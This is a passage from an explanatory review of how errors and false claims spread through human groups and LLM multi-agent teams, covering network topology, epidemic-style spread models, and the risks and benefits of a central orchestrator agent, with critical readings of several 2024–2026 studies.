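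Everyone in the complete network had the message that cleared the false suspect, but these groups still failed because people stayed with the majority. A person whose eight neighbours all agreed gave the same answer as them at least 85% of the time, while a person with one neighbour matched that neighbour about 55% of the time. In the star, the centre saw everyone's answers, but the outer members saw only the centre's and were freer to change their minds.

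The central member was typically the third person to adopt the right answer, so the idea usually reached the centre from the outer members. Once the central member had it, 64% of the outer members who were still wrong later got it right, compared with 29% when the central member did not have it. These percentages don't prove that the central member caused the change, since some groups may have found the late clue easier to understand.

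The versions with mostly one-way links are better evidence, because the researchers assigned them at random. When the central group could send answers out but saw few of the outer members' answers, its members were right 32% of the time, compared with 57% for the centre of the star. The advantage of a hub therefore depended on seeing what others had found.

In this star, unlike the one in the 40-person estimation groups, the outer members received new evidence, so the central member had good reason to follow them. Central members were also chosen at random and given no authority. Shore, Bernstein and Jang warn that real leaders might hold on to their own ideas, and that subordinates might not volunteer contradictory ones.

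### What carries over to teams of LLM agents

*Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology* (Li and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of sparse communication among LLM agents. In a sparse debate, each agent reads only some of the other agents' answers before revising its own. With the GPT and Mistral models of the time, sparse debates were about as accurate as complete ones, or more accurate, and cost much less to run because the agents had less to read.

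This has a simpler explanation than Lazer and Friedman's effect occurring in machines. If debate leaves the agents' average accuracy unchanged, as in Choi and colleagues' urn model, the number of answers each agent reads shouldn't matter much, and a designer can remove links to save money even if doing so doesn't increase exploration.

Choi and colleagues' star network did worse than their complete network, the opposite of the result in the murder mystery task. But their agents received no new evidence between rounds, so the outer agents had no late discoveries to pass on to the hub.

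Neither set of experiments gave agents a rugged problem with a visible score, the situation in Lazer and Friedman's simulation. LLM teams do face such problems, for instance when several agents try to make a program run faster and can time each version. If every agent sees the fastest version so far and starts from it, the team may get stuck, as the data scientists in complete networks did. Letting the agents work separately for a while before comparing results is a reasonable precaution, though the evidence for it comes from people and simulations.

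The precaution could be less useful for LLM agents, because an agent that can rewrite a whole program in one step isn't confined to changing one setting at a time. Boroomand and Smaldino note that simulated agents able to change several digits at once can escape local peaks and will eventually find the best solution, although this may take arbitrarily long.

The other difference is that Lazer and Friedman's agents began with random solutions, while copies of one model may all make the same first attempt. In that case, a slow network has no variety to preserve. If all four people in the tuning example had started with only setting 1 on, the chain would have ended at 60, just as the complete network did. For such a team, giving the agents different starting points or different models may help more than removing links between them.

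When agents can't see a score, they have to judge each other's answers by the arguments and by how many agents agree. This makes them more like the people in the murder mystery, and the main danger is that they keep a popular answer after evidence against it arrives. An experimenter could compare networks by running the murder mystery with LLM agents, releasing the decisive clue after they have agreed on the wrong suspect, and counting how many change their answer.

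## How one false claim spreads through a network

In the murder mystery, people stayed with a wrong answer because most of their neighbours held it too. A false claim that starts with one member has to spread before it can gain that kind of support. Several research groups describe this spread in LLM teams with equations that epidemiologists use for disease. The equations give a condition that determines whether a false claim will multiply or die out.

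### Receiving, adopting, passing on and correcting

Suppose that C, one of the five managers, relies on the false figure of 370 units. In each round, C sends the figure to every neighbour. A neighbour who receives it starts to rely on it with probability β, the adoption probability, and then sends it on from the next round. In each round, anyone who relies on the figure notices the mistake and drops it with probability δ, the correction rate.

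A member who hears the figure from two neighbours has two chances to adopt it. If β is 0.1, the chance of resisting both is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the chance of adopting the figure is 0.19. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, write the whole process as one equation, in which *s<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) is the probability that member *i* relies on the claim in round *t*:

*s<sub>i</sub>*(*t* + 1) = (1 − δ) *s<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) + [1 − *s<sub>i</sub>*(*t*)] × [1 − Π (1 − β *s<sub>j</sub>*(*t*))]

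The first part is the chance that the member already relied on the claim and has not corrected it. The second part is the chance that the member did not rely on it but now adopts it from at least one neighbour. Π is the product over every neighbour *j* who can send messages to *i*.

At the start, hardly anyone relies on the claim, so all these probabilities are small and the equation is approximately:

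*s<sub>i</sub>*(*t* + 1) ≈ (1 − δ) *s<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) + β Σ *s<sub>j</sub>*(*t*)

In a ring, where everyone has two neighbours, the expected number of members who rely on the claim is therefore multiplied by 1 − δ + 2β in each round, so it grows if 2β is greater than δ. In a complete network of five, where everyone has four neighbours, the number grows if 4β is greater than δ.

In a star of five, the hub has four neighbours and each outer member has one, so the calculation needs one more step. Suppose the hub relies on the claim with probability *h* and each outer member with probability *x*. The hub's exposure is 4*x*, and each outer member's is *h*. After a few rounds, *h* and *x* settle into a fixed ratio, and each member's exposure is the same multiple ρ of its own probability. Then 4*x* = ρ*h* and *h* = ρ*x*, which gives ρ<sup>2</sup> = 4 and ρ = 2.

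This multiple is the spectral radius, the largest eigenvalue of the network's link matrix. The link matrix is a table with a 1 wherever one member can send messages to another and a 0 everywhere else. For any network, the condition for early growth is:

β × ρ > δ

| Network with two-way links | Spectral radius for *n* members | 5 members | 26 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 2 cos(π/(*n* + 1)) | 1.73 | 1.99 |
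| Ring | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Star | √(*n* − 1) | 2 | 5 |
| Complete | *n* − 1 | 4 | 25 |

If β is 0.1 and δ is 0.3, a claim grows only where the spectral radius is above 3. Among the teams of five, only the complete network exceeds this limit, and its expected number of believers rises by 10% a round. In the ring and the star, the expected number falls by 10% a round. A star with 26 members also exceeds the limit, but a chain or a ring stays below it at any size.

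### What the spectral radius leaves out

The spectral radius is a poor guide to pipelines, because a false claim can ruin the result by reaching the last agent once, without multiplying. In a chain whose links only run forward, no claim can return to an earlier agent, so the spectral radius is 0 whatever the chain's length, and the growth condition never holds. Yet if each agent adopts its predecessor's claim with probability 0.9, an error by the first of five agents reaches the last with probability 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or 66%.

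Teams are also small and stop after a few rounds. If the expected number of believers grows by 10% per round, one believer becomes 1.3 after three rounds, and if it shrinks by 10%, one becomes 0.7. A debate that ends after three rounds could go wrong in either case. The approximation also counts a claim that returns to its sender as a new exposure, although the sender already relies on it. This overcounting matters far more among five agents than among thousands of people. The spectral radius is also the same wherever the claim starts, but in a five-agent star, a claim reaches four members in one round if it starts at the hub and only one if it starts at an outer member.

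A more basic omission is corrections sent between members. In this model each member corrects itself privately, so an extra link can only do harm. In the managers' ring, D learned that something was wrong because a second figure arrived by another route, and the equation has no term for such a check.

In the equation, every message also has its own chance to persuade. If members instead adopt whatever most of their neighbours say, it takes a group of believers, rather than just one, to spread a false claim through the team. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, measured how large such a group must be to change a naming convention. They recorded how four language models choose between two words given their last five interactions, and used those records to simulate populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. Once the populations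 had settled on one word, the researchers added agents that always used the other.

In a network of 10,000 agents with a few highly connected hubs, the median share of stubborn agents needed to overturn the convention was 16% when they were placed at random, 3% when they occupied the hubs, and 35% when they occupied the least connected positions. For most of the models, the convention was easier to overturn in these networks than in a complete network, so denser connections made it more stable. The epidemic equation gives the opposite result, with density helping a false claim spread. Unlike a factual claim, a convention about which word to use can't be shown wrong by evidence, but agents that judge a claim by how many colleagues repeat it might behave similarly.

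### Enough links to be right, few enough to contain an error

Removing links can keep the spectral radius low, but members need links to compare answers. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) ask when a network can have both a low spectral radius and enough links.

Their spread model has four states. An agent may not have met the claim, may have received it without using it, may be asserting or passing it on, or may have rejected it and still have the correction in its context. An agent that loses the correction, for instance when the system trims its history, can fall for the claim again. The model produces an expected number of new adopters per adopter, *R*:

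*R* = *q* × τ × ρ

*q* is the chance that a receiver is unprotected and adopts the claim before rejecting it. The exposure τ is the average number of times an adopter exposes each neighbour to the claim before correcting itself. A claim tends to multiply if *R* is above 1 and to die out if *R* is below 1, which is the earlier condition written as a ratio. The extra states show where each safeguard acts. Checking claims in advance and rejecting them on arrival both reduce *q*, while faster correction reduces τ. If agents protect themselves in advance as often as they lose old corrections, half of them are protected at any time, which halves *R*.

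For reliability, Niu and colleagues assume that each agent takes one majority vote over its own answer and its neighbours' answers, with all errors independent. In their worked example, 32 agents are each right 65% of the time and must reach 90% after voting. That takes 17 votes, so every agent needs at least 16 neighbours. The spectral radius of a two-way network is never smaller than the average number of neighbours, so it must be at least 16 as well. With τ at 0.12, whether a suitable network exists depends on *q*:

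| *q* | *R* with 16 neighbours each | Most neighbours each with *R* below 1 | Networks that meet both demands, if all agents have equally many neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.32 | 31 (complete network) | 16 to 31 neighbours each |
| 1/3 | 0.64 | 24 | 16 to 24 neighbours each |
| 2/3 | 1.28 | 12 | none |

In the last row, any network dense enough to be reliable is also dense enough for a false claim to multiply, and rearranging the links cannot fix that. The designer would have to make the agents more accurate or more sceptical.

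The clash depends heavily on how accurate the agents are. If each is right 80% of the time instead of 65%, a majority vote of five is right 94% of the time, so four neighbours are enough and *R* can be as low as 0.32 even when *q* is 2/3. Shared errors make the clash worse. If agents that are right 65% of the time give one common answer on half the questions and independent answers on the rest, the majority's accuracy can never exceed 82.5%, however many neighbours vote. No network then reaches 90%, but every added link still exposes another agent to false claims.

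Niu and colleagues also ran 21,000 simulations of a false claim spreading among 32 agents, and counted a run as an outbreak if at least seven agents adopted the claim. Outbreaks became more common gradually as *R* passed the threshold of 1, and most runs just above it still had none. With *q* at 1/3, outbreaks occurred in 4.6% of runs when each agent had 16 neighbours (*R* = 0.64) and in 19.6% when each had 30 (*R* = 1.20).

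### The same messages divided among more neighbours

These results assume that each new link adds exposure, which is reasonable when an agent posts one message that all its neighbours read. But suppose an agent can send only six messages before it corrects itself. If one message in ten persuades its reader, the agent creates about 0.6 new adopters whether it sends three messages to each of two neighbours or one to each of six.

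Niu and colleagues prove that *R* equals *q* × *b* in every network where each member can send to someone, provided that every sender divides a fixed budget of exposure *b* among its neighbours and all receivers are equally susceptible. Density then has no effect on the threshold. The same algebra applies if receivers have the fixed budget, so that an agent with twice as many messages to read gives each one half the weight.

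The threshold does not fully determine the outcome, though. In simulations with a fixed budget and *R* at 1.2, the share of runs with an outbreak ranged from 15.8% to 28.2% depending on the number of neighbours. But the claim that dense networks spread errors more easily is incomplete without the number of messages each agent sends and the amount of attention its readers give them.

### An experiment whose answer was built in

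Niu and colleagues then used six copies of xAI's grok-4.3 to test the effect of adding links between agents. The copies worked on 36 fictional problems, each with two possible answers. Each agent had a private source that supported the right answer, with a displayed reliability of 0.74, 0.78, 0.80, 0.82, 0.86 or 0.90. The researchers started the spread by giving one agent the wrong answer, which its neighbours then received with a displayed reliability of 0.80. Each agent decided once, when the wrong answer first reached it. The researchers followed the spread to its end on 12 problems and stopped after the first step on the other 24.

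| Network | Neighbours each | Average number of neighbours who adopted the seed error | Share of exposed neighbours who adopted it | Share of the other five agents who ever adopted it (12 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.200 |
| Ring with extra links | 4 | 1.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Complete | 5 | 1.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

The number of adopters rose in exact proportion to the number of neighbours because grok-4.3 followed the displayed numbers in all 420 decisions. It adopted the wrong answer when its own source had a reliability of 0.74 or 0.78, answered "unsure" at 0.80, and kept the right answer otherwise. Two of the six reliabilities led to adoption, and the researchers rotated them evenly among the agents, so one exposed neighbour in three had to adopt the error. Anyone could have calculated the first-step results without running the model.

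The last column is slightly more informative. In the ring, an agent that keeps the right answer doesn't pass the error on, so it can keep the error from reaching a susceptible agent further along. When each agent had four neighbours, the error reached every agent that would accept it, so the last few links made no difference. The experiment therefore confirms that more links expose more agents when exposure per link is fixed. As Niu and colleagues acknowledge, it does not estimate how readily agents believe each other's spontaneous mistakes.

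### Fitting the equation to real runs

Xie and colleagues went further and fitted their equation to records of LLM teams. In the main fit, five agents exchanged messages for five rounds, with 20 trials for each network. The seed was a random codeword, and an agent counted as having adopted it if its output contained the exact string. The researchers then searched for the values of β and δ that best reproduced the average share of agents with the codeword. These are the results for three of their four networks:

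| Network of five | Spectral radius | Fitted β | Fitted δ | β × spectral radius | Share of agents with the codeword at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |
| Star | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.34 | 100% |
| Complete | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 1.48 | 98% |

The fitted curves missed the observed shares by only about three to four percentage points, but a close match was easy to get because each fit adjusted two numbers to match four points on a curve that mostly rises and levels off. The fit also started all five agents at the same adoption probability, which discards the information about where the codeword began. Because a codeword carries no meaning, no agent had evidence against it or any reason to object, so the fitted β measures copying rather than belief.

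The one-way chain shows the problem with the growth condition most clearly. Its spectral radius is 0, so it fails the condition by definition, but the codeword still reached 92% of the agents.

Xie and colleagues intend β to capture how susceptible the agents are, with the network entering separately through the link matrix. If the model worked as intended, β would be about the same in every network. Instead it fell from 0.92 in the chain to 0.37 in the complete network, and β times the spectral radius was almost equal for the star and the complete network. This is roughly what one would expect if agents with more messages to read gave less weight to each, as they would if their total attention were fixed. Twenty trials with a codeword can't establish this explanation, but they suggest that designers should not use a β measured in one network to predict spread in another.

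A second fit used records of false claims that the researchers had planted in six existing systems, and it was typically off by about 17 percentage points. Two of these systems, CrewAI and LangGraph, are star networks. The false claim reached the final result in 42% of CrewAI's runs (fitted β of 0.22) and 99.7% of LangGraph's (fitted β of 0.47). The difference must come from how the systems assign work and reuse messages, because the basic network is the same.

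The condition for growth did not distinguish successful containment from failure either. When Xie and colleagues added their message-tracking layer, in its strictest setting, to LangGraph, the claim reached only 4% of the agents. The fitted values, 0.04 for β and 0 for δ, still satisfied the condition, because any positive β does in a two-way star when δ is 0. The researchers describe their risk measure as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor.

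Their simpler observations may be more useful than the fits. They placed an outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's instructions. In five of the six systems every agent ended up relying on it, and in the sixth an average of 89% did, even though several systems had a reviewer. But agents are supposed to follow their instructions, so an error there probably spreads more easily than one in another agent's message. They also argue that errors become harder to reverse with time. They report that a team accumulated 1.0 polluted rounds before a correction at step 2, and 3.9 before one at step 6. This measure counts the wrong material produced before the correction, so it would rise with delay even if late corrections worked perfectly.

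The thresholds in other epidemic models of LLM teams have similar problems. In Jamshidi (2026), *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, the adoption probability depends on the sender's confidence, the disagreement between the two agents and the structure of the network. Six agents answered 1,317 questions over five rounds, and each unsupported claim produced an estimated 1.08 new ones, or 1.21 in a "scale-free" network. A scale-free network has a few members with far more links than the rest, which six agents can hardly form. If each round is one generation, a value of 1.08 amounts to less than 50% growth over the whole run, so exceeding the threshold of 1 matters little.

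*Contagion Networks* (Liu, 2026) models how agents that grade other agents' work pass on their preferences. Liu sets each agent's influence on itself to 1, so any network where all the agents influence each other has a spectral radius above the threshold of 1, even if a preference barely spreads through it. Liu acknowledges this and leaves a more conventional threshold to later work.

### How often agents adopt a colleague's honest mistake

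The better evidence on agents adopting false claims comes from *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026), which doesn't use an epidemic equation. In the debates it studied, no agent tried to deceive, but some had read a false passage. Three copies of one model debated for up to five turns, then either voted or took the last speaker's answer as their consensus. The questions covered facts, common sense and moral judgment. The researchers tested three models with downloadable weights: Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B.

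When one of the three agents had read the false passage, it gave the intended wrong answer in the first turn in 30% to 64% of debates, depending on the model and task. The researchers then counted how often an agent that had not read the passage switched in the next turn to the answer of an agent it disagreed with. The misinformed agent was no more persuasive than other dissenting agents, and from the first turn to the second it was less persuasive in all nine combinations of model and task, partly because the other dissenters were usually right. It changed more answers overall because it disagreed with the other agents far more often, in 50% to 93% of pairs compared with 7% to 39% for other agents.

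Colleagues adopted the misinformed agent's answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last in each turn, but in 0% to 17% when it spoke first. All three agents read each other with either speaking order, so the link matrix was the same. A model with one β for the whole team therefore can't account for the effect of speaking order.

On the common-sense questions, true claims also spread more readily than false ones. Giving one agent a true passage produced 48% to 81% of the gain from giving it to all three, while giving one agent a false passage produced only 25% to 28% of the corresponding loss. The gap was smaller on the factual questions, and one model showed none there. So these agents have some ability to tell true claims from false ones, which the epidemic equations include only as a fixed rejection rate.

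That ability didn't make debate safer than voting when one agent was misinformed. Becker and colleagues compared each debate with a vote among three separate agents, one of which had read the same false passage. Debate was never significantly better, and on the moral questions it was worse by 7 to 12 percentage points when it ended in a vote. The team mostly withstood the false passage because the two agents that hadn't read it outnumbered the one that had. When two or three agents had read the passage, debate often did better than the separate vote, by up to 24 points when it ended in a vote and up to 29 when it ended by consensus. Llama was an exception on some tasks.

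These rates apply to especially effective misinformation. The debates used only passages that two LLM judges had confirmed as supporting the wrong answer. On the moral and common-sense questions, these passages did three to seven times as much damage to a single agent as passages the judges had not confirmed. Warning agents in one sentence that the extra information might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points of accuracy under voting when all three agents had read the passage. In the spread model, the warning affects the first adoption of the false claim, before any agent has sent a message. Adding a checking agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote never raised accuracy, perhaps because the other agents had already committed to their answers.

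### The case for moderately sparse networks

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) directly tested both the benefits and the harm of network density in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. Six agents based on GPT-3.5 answered multiple-choice questions in networks ranging from a chain to a complete network. The researchers took 500 questions that the team had answered correctly, made one agent give a wrong answer, and checked whether the final answer became wrong. They then took 500 questions that the team had got wrong and gave one agent the right answer.

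Errors and right answers both spread more as the number of links increased. The score for spreading errors was up to 19% lower in the chain than in the complete network, and the score for spreading right answers was 10.5% higher in the complete network than in the chain. Accuracy was highest in networks with an intermediate number of links. These results fit the trade-off in Niu and colleagues' theory. Unlike the grok-4.3 experiment, this one did not dictate how the model used other agents' messages.

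Shen and colleagues divide each agent's effect by the square root of its number of links, so the scores are not simply the share of answers that changed. This division lowers the scores of dense networks, so the actual difference between the chain and the complete network should be proportionally larger than the difference in their scores.

All the networks in the experiment also run in one direction. Agents work in a fixed order, and even in the "complete" network each agent reads only those before it, so no agent can send an objection back. The spectral radius is 0 in every network, so the theory's threshold gives no reason to expect differences between them. The experiment found differences anyway, so it supports the trade-off but not the threshold.

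In later tests with GPT-4o, the advantage of moderate density was small. Across six benchmarks, a random network averaged 85.3%, the chain 84.5% and the complete network 82.2%. A standard debate, which also normally links every agent, averaged 87.5%, so how agents exchange and revise answers may matter more than how many links they have. Shen and colleagues trained a separate program to design a network for each question, and this approach reached 91.4%. They recommend many links around accurate agents and few around error-prone ones, which requires some way to tell them apart.

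Sparse networks were not safer against every kind of error. When the researchers put hostile instructions into a single agent, accuracy in the chain and tree networks fell by up to 11.8%.

### Following an error from agent to agent

A single β can't describe agents with different roles, and a threshold is of little use for a workflow that runs only once. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, avoid both problems by measuring each agent separately. They run the same question twice, with and without a planted error, and another LLM scores how much each agent's input and output changed. From these scores they estimate how strongly each agent passes on each of four kinds of error, including factual mistakes and unsupported statements.

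Multiplying the shares passed on along each path, then adding the products, predicts how much of an error reaches the team's final answer. Suppose A passes on 80% of an error to both B and C, B passes on 50% of what it receives, C passes on 25%, and both report to D, which passes on 40%. The path through B contributes 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the path through C contributes 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.08, so the final answer contains 24% of the original error. If agents work in several rounds, each turn counts as a new step, so every path is finite. The method works equally well for one-way chains, where the spectral radius is not a useful predictor.

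Yu and colleagues tested this with three Qwen models in six kinds of workflow. The predictions ranked conditions well by how much error reached the final output, with an average rank correlation of 0.84 (1 is a perfect ranking). A direct calculation from the original error to the final output, which ignored the steps in between, reached 0.47. The predicted amounts of error were only slightly closer to the actual amounts than those from the direct calculation. They were off by an average of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.26. Across the ten subject areas of their benchmark, ErrPropBench-10, the average difference ranged from 0.02 to 0.49. The method can therefore help a designer decide which workflow to worry about, but not predict how often it will fail.

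The measurements are also uncertain because they depend on an LLM's judgment. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the LLM chosen as judge agreed with stronger reference models at 0.87 on factual errors but 0.60 on unsupported statements. Yu and colleagues note that this check doesn't validate the scores behind their earlier predictions, which used a different scoring procedure.

The same approach can also trace damage back to its source. When the researchers disabled one agent, a version of their method identified it in 77% of cases, compared with 43% for picking the agent whose work had deteriorated most. This test was limited because the disabled agent was always the first one in the workflow. In a separate experiment with disabled agents, restoring the original instructions of the one agent the method selected raised accuracy from about 17% to 31%, close to the 32% the team achieved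 with no agents disabled.

In their experiments, accuracy fell most when the planted error was in material that every agent received. The average drop was 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with only about 2 to 4 points when the error was in one agent's input. Removing links between agents can't contain a shared error, because each agent reads it directly in the source document. The drop also varied between workflows. With the model Qwen2.5-14B, a shared error reduced accuracy from 38% to 8% in a team whose agents exchanged messages freely, but only from 34% to 28% in a team with a feedback loop.

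## The central agent as checker and as point of failure

In a star, every worker starts from the hub's instructions, so a mistake in them is a shared error, like the ones Yu and colleagues planted in source documents. But the hub also reads everything the workers send back, so it has the best chance of stopping a worker's mistake before anyone else relies on it. A hub can therefore reduce a team's errors or add to them, depending on how many it catches and how many it makes.

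### How much a checking hub can remove

Suppose a job has five parts and a different worker does each one. Each part is wrong 10% of the time, the workers' mistakes are independent, and one wrong part makes the whole job wrong. If nobody checks, all five parts are right with probability 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.59, so about 41% of runs contain an error.

Now suppose a hub reads all five parts and repairs 80% of the errors. Each part stays wrong with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so 1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup>, or just under 10%, of runs contain an error. But the hub also has its own work, such as dividing up the job and combining the parts. If it makes a mistake in 10% of runs, a run is error-free with probability 0.9 × 0.98<sup>5</sup> = 0.81, and about 19% of runs contain an error. The hub still more than halves the failure rate, but about half of the remaining failures involve its own mistakes.

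This calculation assumes that the hub never replaces a right answer with a wrong one, which is optimistic, given that Choi and colleagues' centralized teams did worse than a single agent. It also assumes that the hub can recognize an error. When five workers do five different parts, the hub may have nothing to compare. In the managers' example, C can't tell from the five production figures alone that B's should be 310 and not 370. A hub can compare answers if two workers have done the same part, as in Huang and colleagues' hierarchical systems, or if the parts have to fit together, as when one worker's code calls another's. Otherwise it has to redo the work or test it with a tool.

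The most important assumption is that the hub doesn't share the workers' blind spots. Suppose half of the workers' errors come from a knowledge gap that the hub shares, which is plausible if all the agents are copies of one model. The hub catches none of these errors and 80% of the rest, or 40% overall. Errors then remain in 27% of runs, or 34% once the hub's own mistakes are included. A designer who tested the hub only on planted errors outside that gap would still measure a catch rate of 80%.

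### A formal bound and what it leaves out

Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, gives formulas for both parts of this argument. The first covers shared blind spots. If *p* is the chance that a worker is wrong, *q* the chance that the checker would miss an error, and ρ the correlation between the two, an error gets through with probability:

*pq* + ρ √[*p*(1 − *p*) *q*(1 − *q*)]

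In the example, *p* is 0.1 and *q* is 0.2, so this comes to 0.02 + 0.12ρ. With a correlation of one-third, the result is 0.06, the same as when the hub shares half of the workers' errors. At two-thirds, the highest correlation these values allow, the result is 0.10, and the hub catches none of the workers' errors. Ordinary software has the same problem. Banu cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written programs failed on the same inputs substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

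The second formula bounds what Banu calls error amplification, the team's failure rate divided by the error rate *p* of one worker on one part. For *n* workers whose outputs nobody checks, amplification is at most *n*. With a hub that detects a share *d* of the errors, it is at most *n*(1 − *d*). Each part then stays wrong with probability *p*(1 − *d*). The team fails if at least one part is wrong, and the chance of that is at most the sum of these probabilities, *np*(1 − *d*). Dividing by *p* gives the bound. In the example, the bounds are 5 without checking and 1 with the hub, and the exact values are 4.1 and 0.96.

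The bound has no term for the hub's own mistakes. If the hub errs in a share *h* of runs, the same reasoning gives:

*A* ≤ *n*(1 − *d*) + *h*/*p*

This raises the bound in the example from 1 to 2, and the exact value to 1.9. The added term matters most when the workers are accurate. If they are wrong 1% of the time and the hub 10%, *h*/*p* alone is 10.

The theorem also takes the detection rate as given. Banu reasons that a hub can compare the outputs with each other and with the original task, while a step that only joins them cannot. This explains why *d* might be above zero, but nothing in the network determines its size. The word "amplification" can also mislead, because the ratio compares a team doing five parts with an agent doing one. A single agent that did all five parts with the same error rate would also fail 41% of the time. Banu notes that the theorem matches the order of the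 factors Kim and colleagues measured, 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralized ones, but that their measure is too different for the formula to reproduce the values.

### Putting the error at the center

Huang and colleagues tested hierarchical systems in which the faulty agent was always a worker, never the judge or critic that gave the final answer. The small performance losses in those systems therefore measure how well a reliable central agent limits the damage from a faulty worker.

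Xie and colleagues compared the two positions by adding a false claim to the instructions of either the hub or one worker in two star-shaped systems, each with four agents. In the CrewAI system, the hub was a manager and the workers were a researcher, a developer and a reviewer. In the LangGraph system, the hub was a supervisor that called on one worker at a time, either a planner, a coder or a reviewer.

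| System | Claim starts at the hub | Claim starts at a worker | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% | 6.3 |
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% | 10.3 |

The percentages are infection rates. In the same researchers' other tests of these systems, the infection rate is the share of agents relying on the claim at the end. Xie and colleagues conclude that LangGraph's supervisor acts as a strict barrier between workers.

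The numbers don't quite support that. One infected agent out of four is 25%, so an average of 9.7% would mean that in at least 61% of runs no agent relied on the claim, not even the worker whose instructions contained it. For CrewAI, the figure is at least 36% of runs. Perhaps the supervisor never called on that worker, or the worker's subtask had nothing to do with the claim. Either would lower the infection rate even if the hub checked nothing.

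Xie and colleagues' explanation, based on the spectral radius, also accounts for only part of the gap. In their model, a claim's early growth is proportional to the starting agent's entry in the principal eigenvector, which describes the fastest-growing pattern of spread. For a hub with three workers, the hub's entry is √3 (about 1.7) times a worker's. The observed ratios of 6 and 10 probably owe more to the hub's role in writing everyone's instructions. The experiment is good evidence that a false claim in the hub's instructions reaches everyone in these two systems, but much weaker evidence that hubs filter out workers' errors.

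*Sherlock* (2025) tested position more broadly, by planting faults in one step at a time across more than 100 LLM-designed workflows and collecting over 15,000 runs. Faults in the final step damaged the result most, followed by those in the first step, then those in the middle. Steps that combined many inputs were also more vulnerable. An orchestrator usually has all three risks, because it plans the work, reads every report and writes the final answer. The final-step result is unsurprising, since no later step can repair a fault there. Final steps may also tend to have many inputs, which would make the effects of position and input count hard to separate.

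*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces 95 failed runs of real systems back to their origins. In 20% of the failures of CaptainAgent, a system in which a manager assembles a group of agents, the manager had given the group the wrong task. Careful work by the group can't fix that error unless a member goes back to the original request. The 20% is a share of failed runs, so it doesn't measure how often managers make this mistake across all runs.

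The hub's ability also affects the result more than the workers' does. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) reports tests on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require several steps and tools. The hub, called the orchestrator, had 8 billion parameters, a rough measure of size. When it could reason at length before acting, the team scored 23.0 with workers of 1.7 billion parameters, 23.0 with workers of 8 billion and 23.6 with workers of 32 billion. Without that reasoning, the score depended more on the workers and ranged from 7.9 to 13.3. The tests measured skill and included no planted errors, but they suggest that a weak orchestrator can lower a team's score more than weak workers can.

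### When the hub has too much to read

The calculation for five workers assumed a fixed catch rate, but a hub may catch a smaller share of errors when it has more to read. With ten parts instead of five, a hub that still caught 80% of errors would miss at least one in 18% of runs. If its catch rate fell to 50%, it would miss at least one in 40% of runs, which is about the same as the error rate for five workers with no checking.

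The human evidence on saturation of the central member is mostly about speed. Shaw used saturation to explain why star networks lost their speed advantage on problems that needed calculation. In Leavitt's experiment, the one central member who became confused had misunderstood short messages, not received too many.

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) points out that an LLM hub's context window firmly limits how much it can read from its workers. A window of 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) holds 100 reports of 2,000 tokens each, which ten workers would produce in ten rounds. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) points out that an orchestrator that schedules the work relies on its history to track the task's progress, so it can lose track once the system starts cutting that history. The paper proposes letting ordinary code run the schedule and call the model only for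 particular steps.

A central agent may mix up its workers long before its context window is full. *Dynamic Attentional Context Scoping* (Patel, 2026) tested an orchestrator that answered questions from several agents, such as how to search a graph or which text encoding to use. One version had every agent's full history in its context, while the other had the full history of the agent asking the question and a short status note for each of the rest. The first three rows of the table come from scripted agents, which asked prepared questions at set points, and the last two come from LLM agents that wrote their own questions.

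| Agents asking | Tokens in context, all histories | Correct answers, all histories | Correct answers, one history plus notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 scripted | 1,191 | 60.0% | 96.7% |
| 5 scripted | 1,720 | 38.7% | 96.7% |
| 10 scripted | 2,883 | 21.0% | 90.0% |
| 3 LLM agents | 1,361 | 62.6% | 79.8% |
| 5 LLM agents | 2,275 | 63.3% | 83.7% |

Accuracy fell from 60% to 21% even though 2,883 tokens filled less than 2% of that model's window, so a full window does not explain the drop. The orchestrator's wrong advice often belonged to another agent's problem. Accuracy this low on so little text may also mean that the prompt made it hard to tell which agent had sent a request.

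With LLM agents, the accuracy of the version with all the histories stayed level between three and five agents. Patel describes the second version's advantage as growing with team size here too, from 17 to 20 percentage points, but it grew only because the second version improved. The orchestrator's model also changed between the two sets of tests, from MiniMax-M2.7 to Claude Haiku 4.5, so the difference may come from the model rather than the agents. With ten trials for each condition, the study shows that irrelevant histories can hurt a hub's answers, but it is still uncertain whether the harm grows with team size in a real LLM team.

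### Warnings that don't survive the summary

Short status notes give the hub less to read, but they also remove details it would need to compare the workers' results. In Patel's system, each note contains at most 100 tokens about an agent's latest output. If the notes still don't fit, the program shortens those of the agents with the lowest stated urgency first. If a worker reports an important anomaly but gives it low urgency, its note would be among the first shortened, and the anomaly could be lost. The tests measured advice to one agent at a time, so they don't show how often a hub working from notes misses a conflict between two agents.

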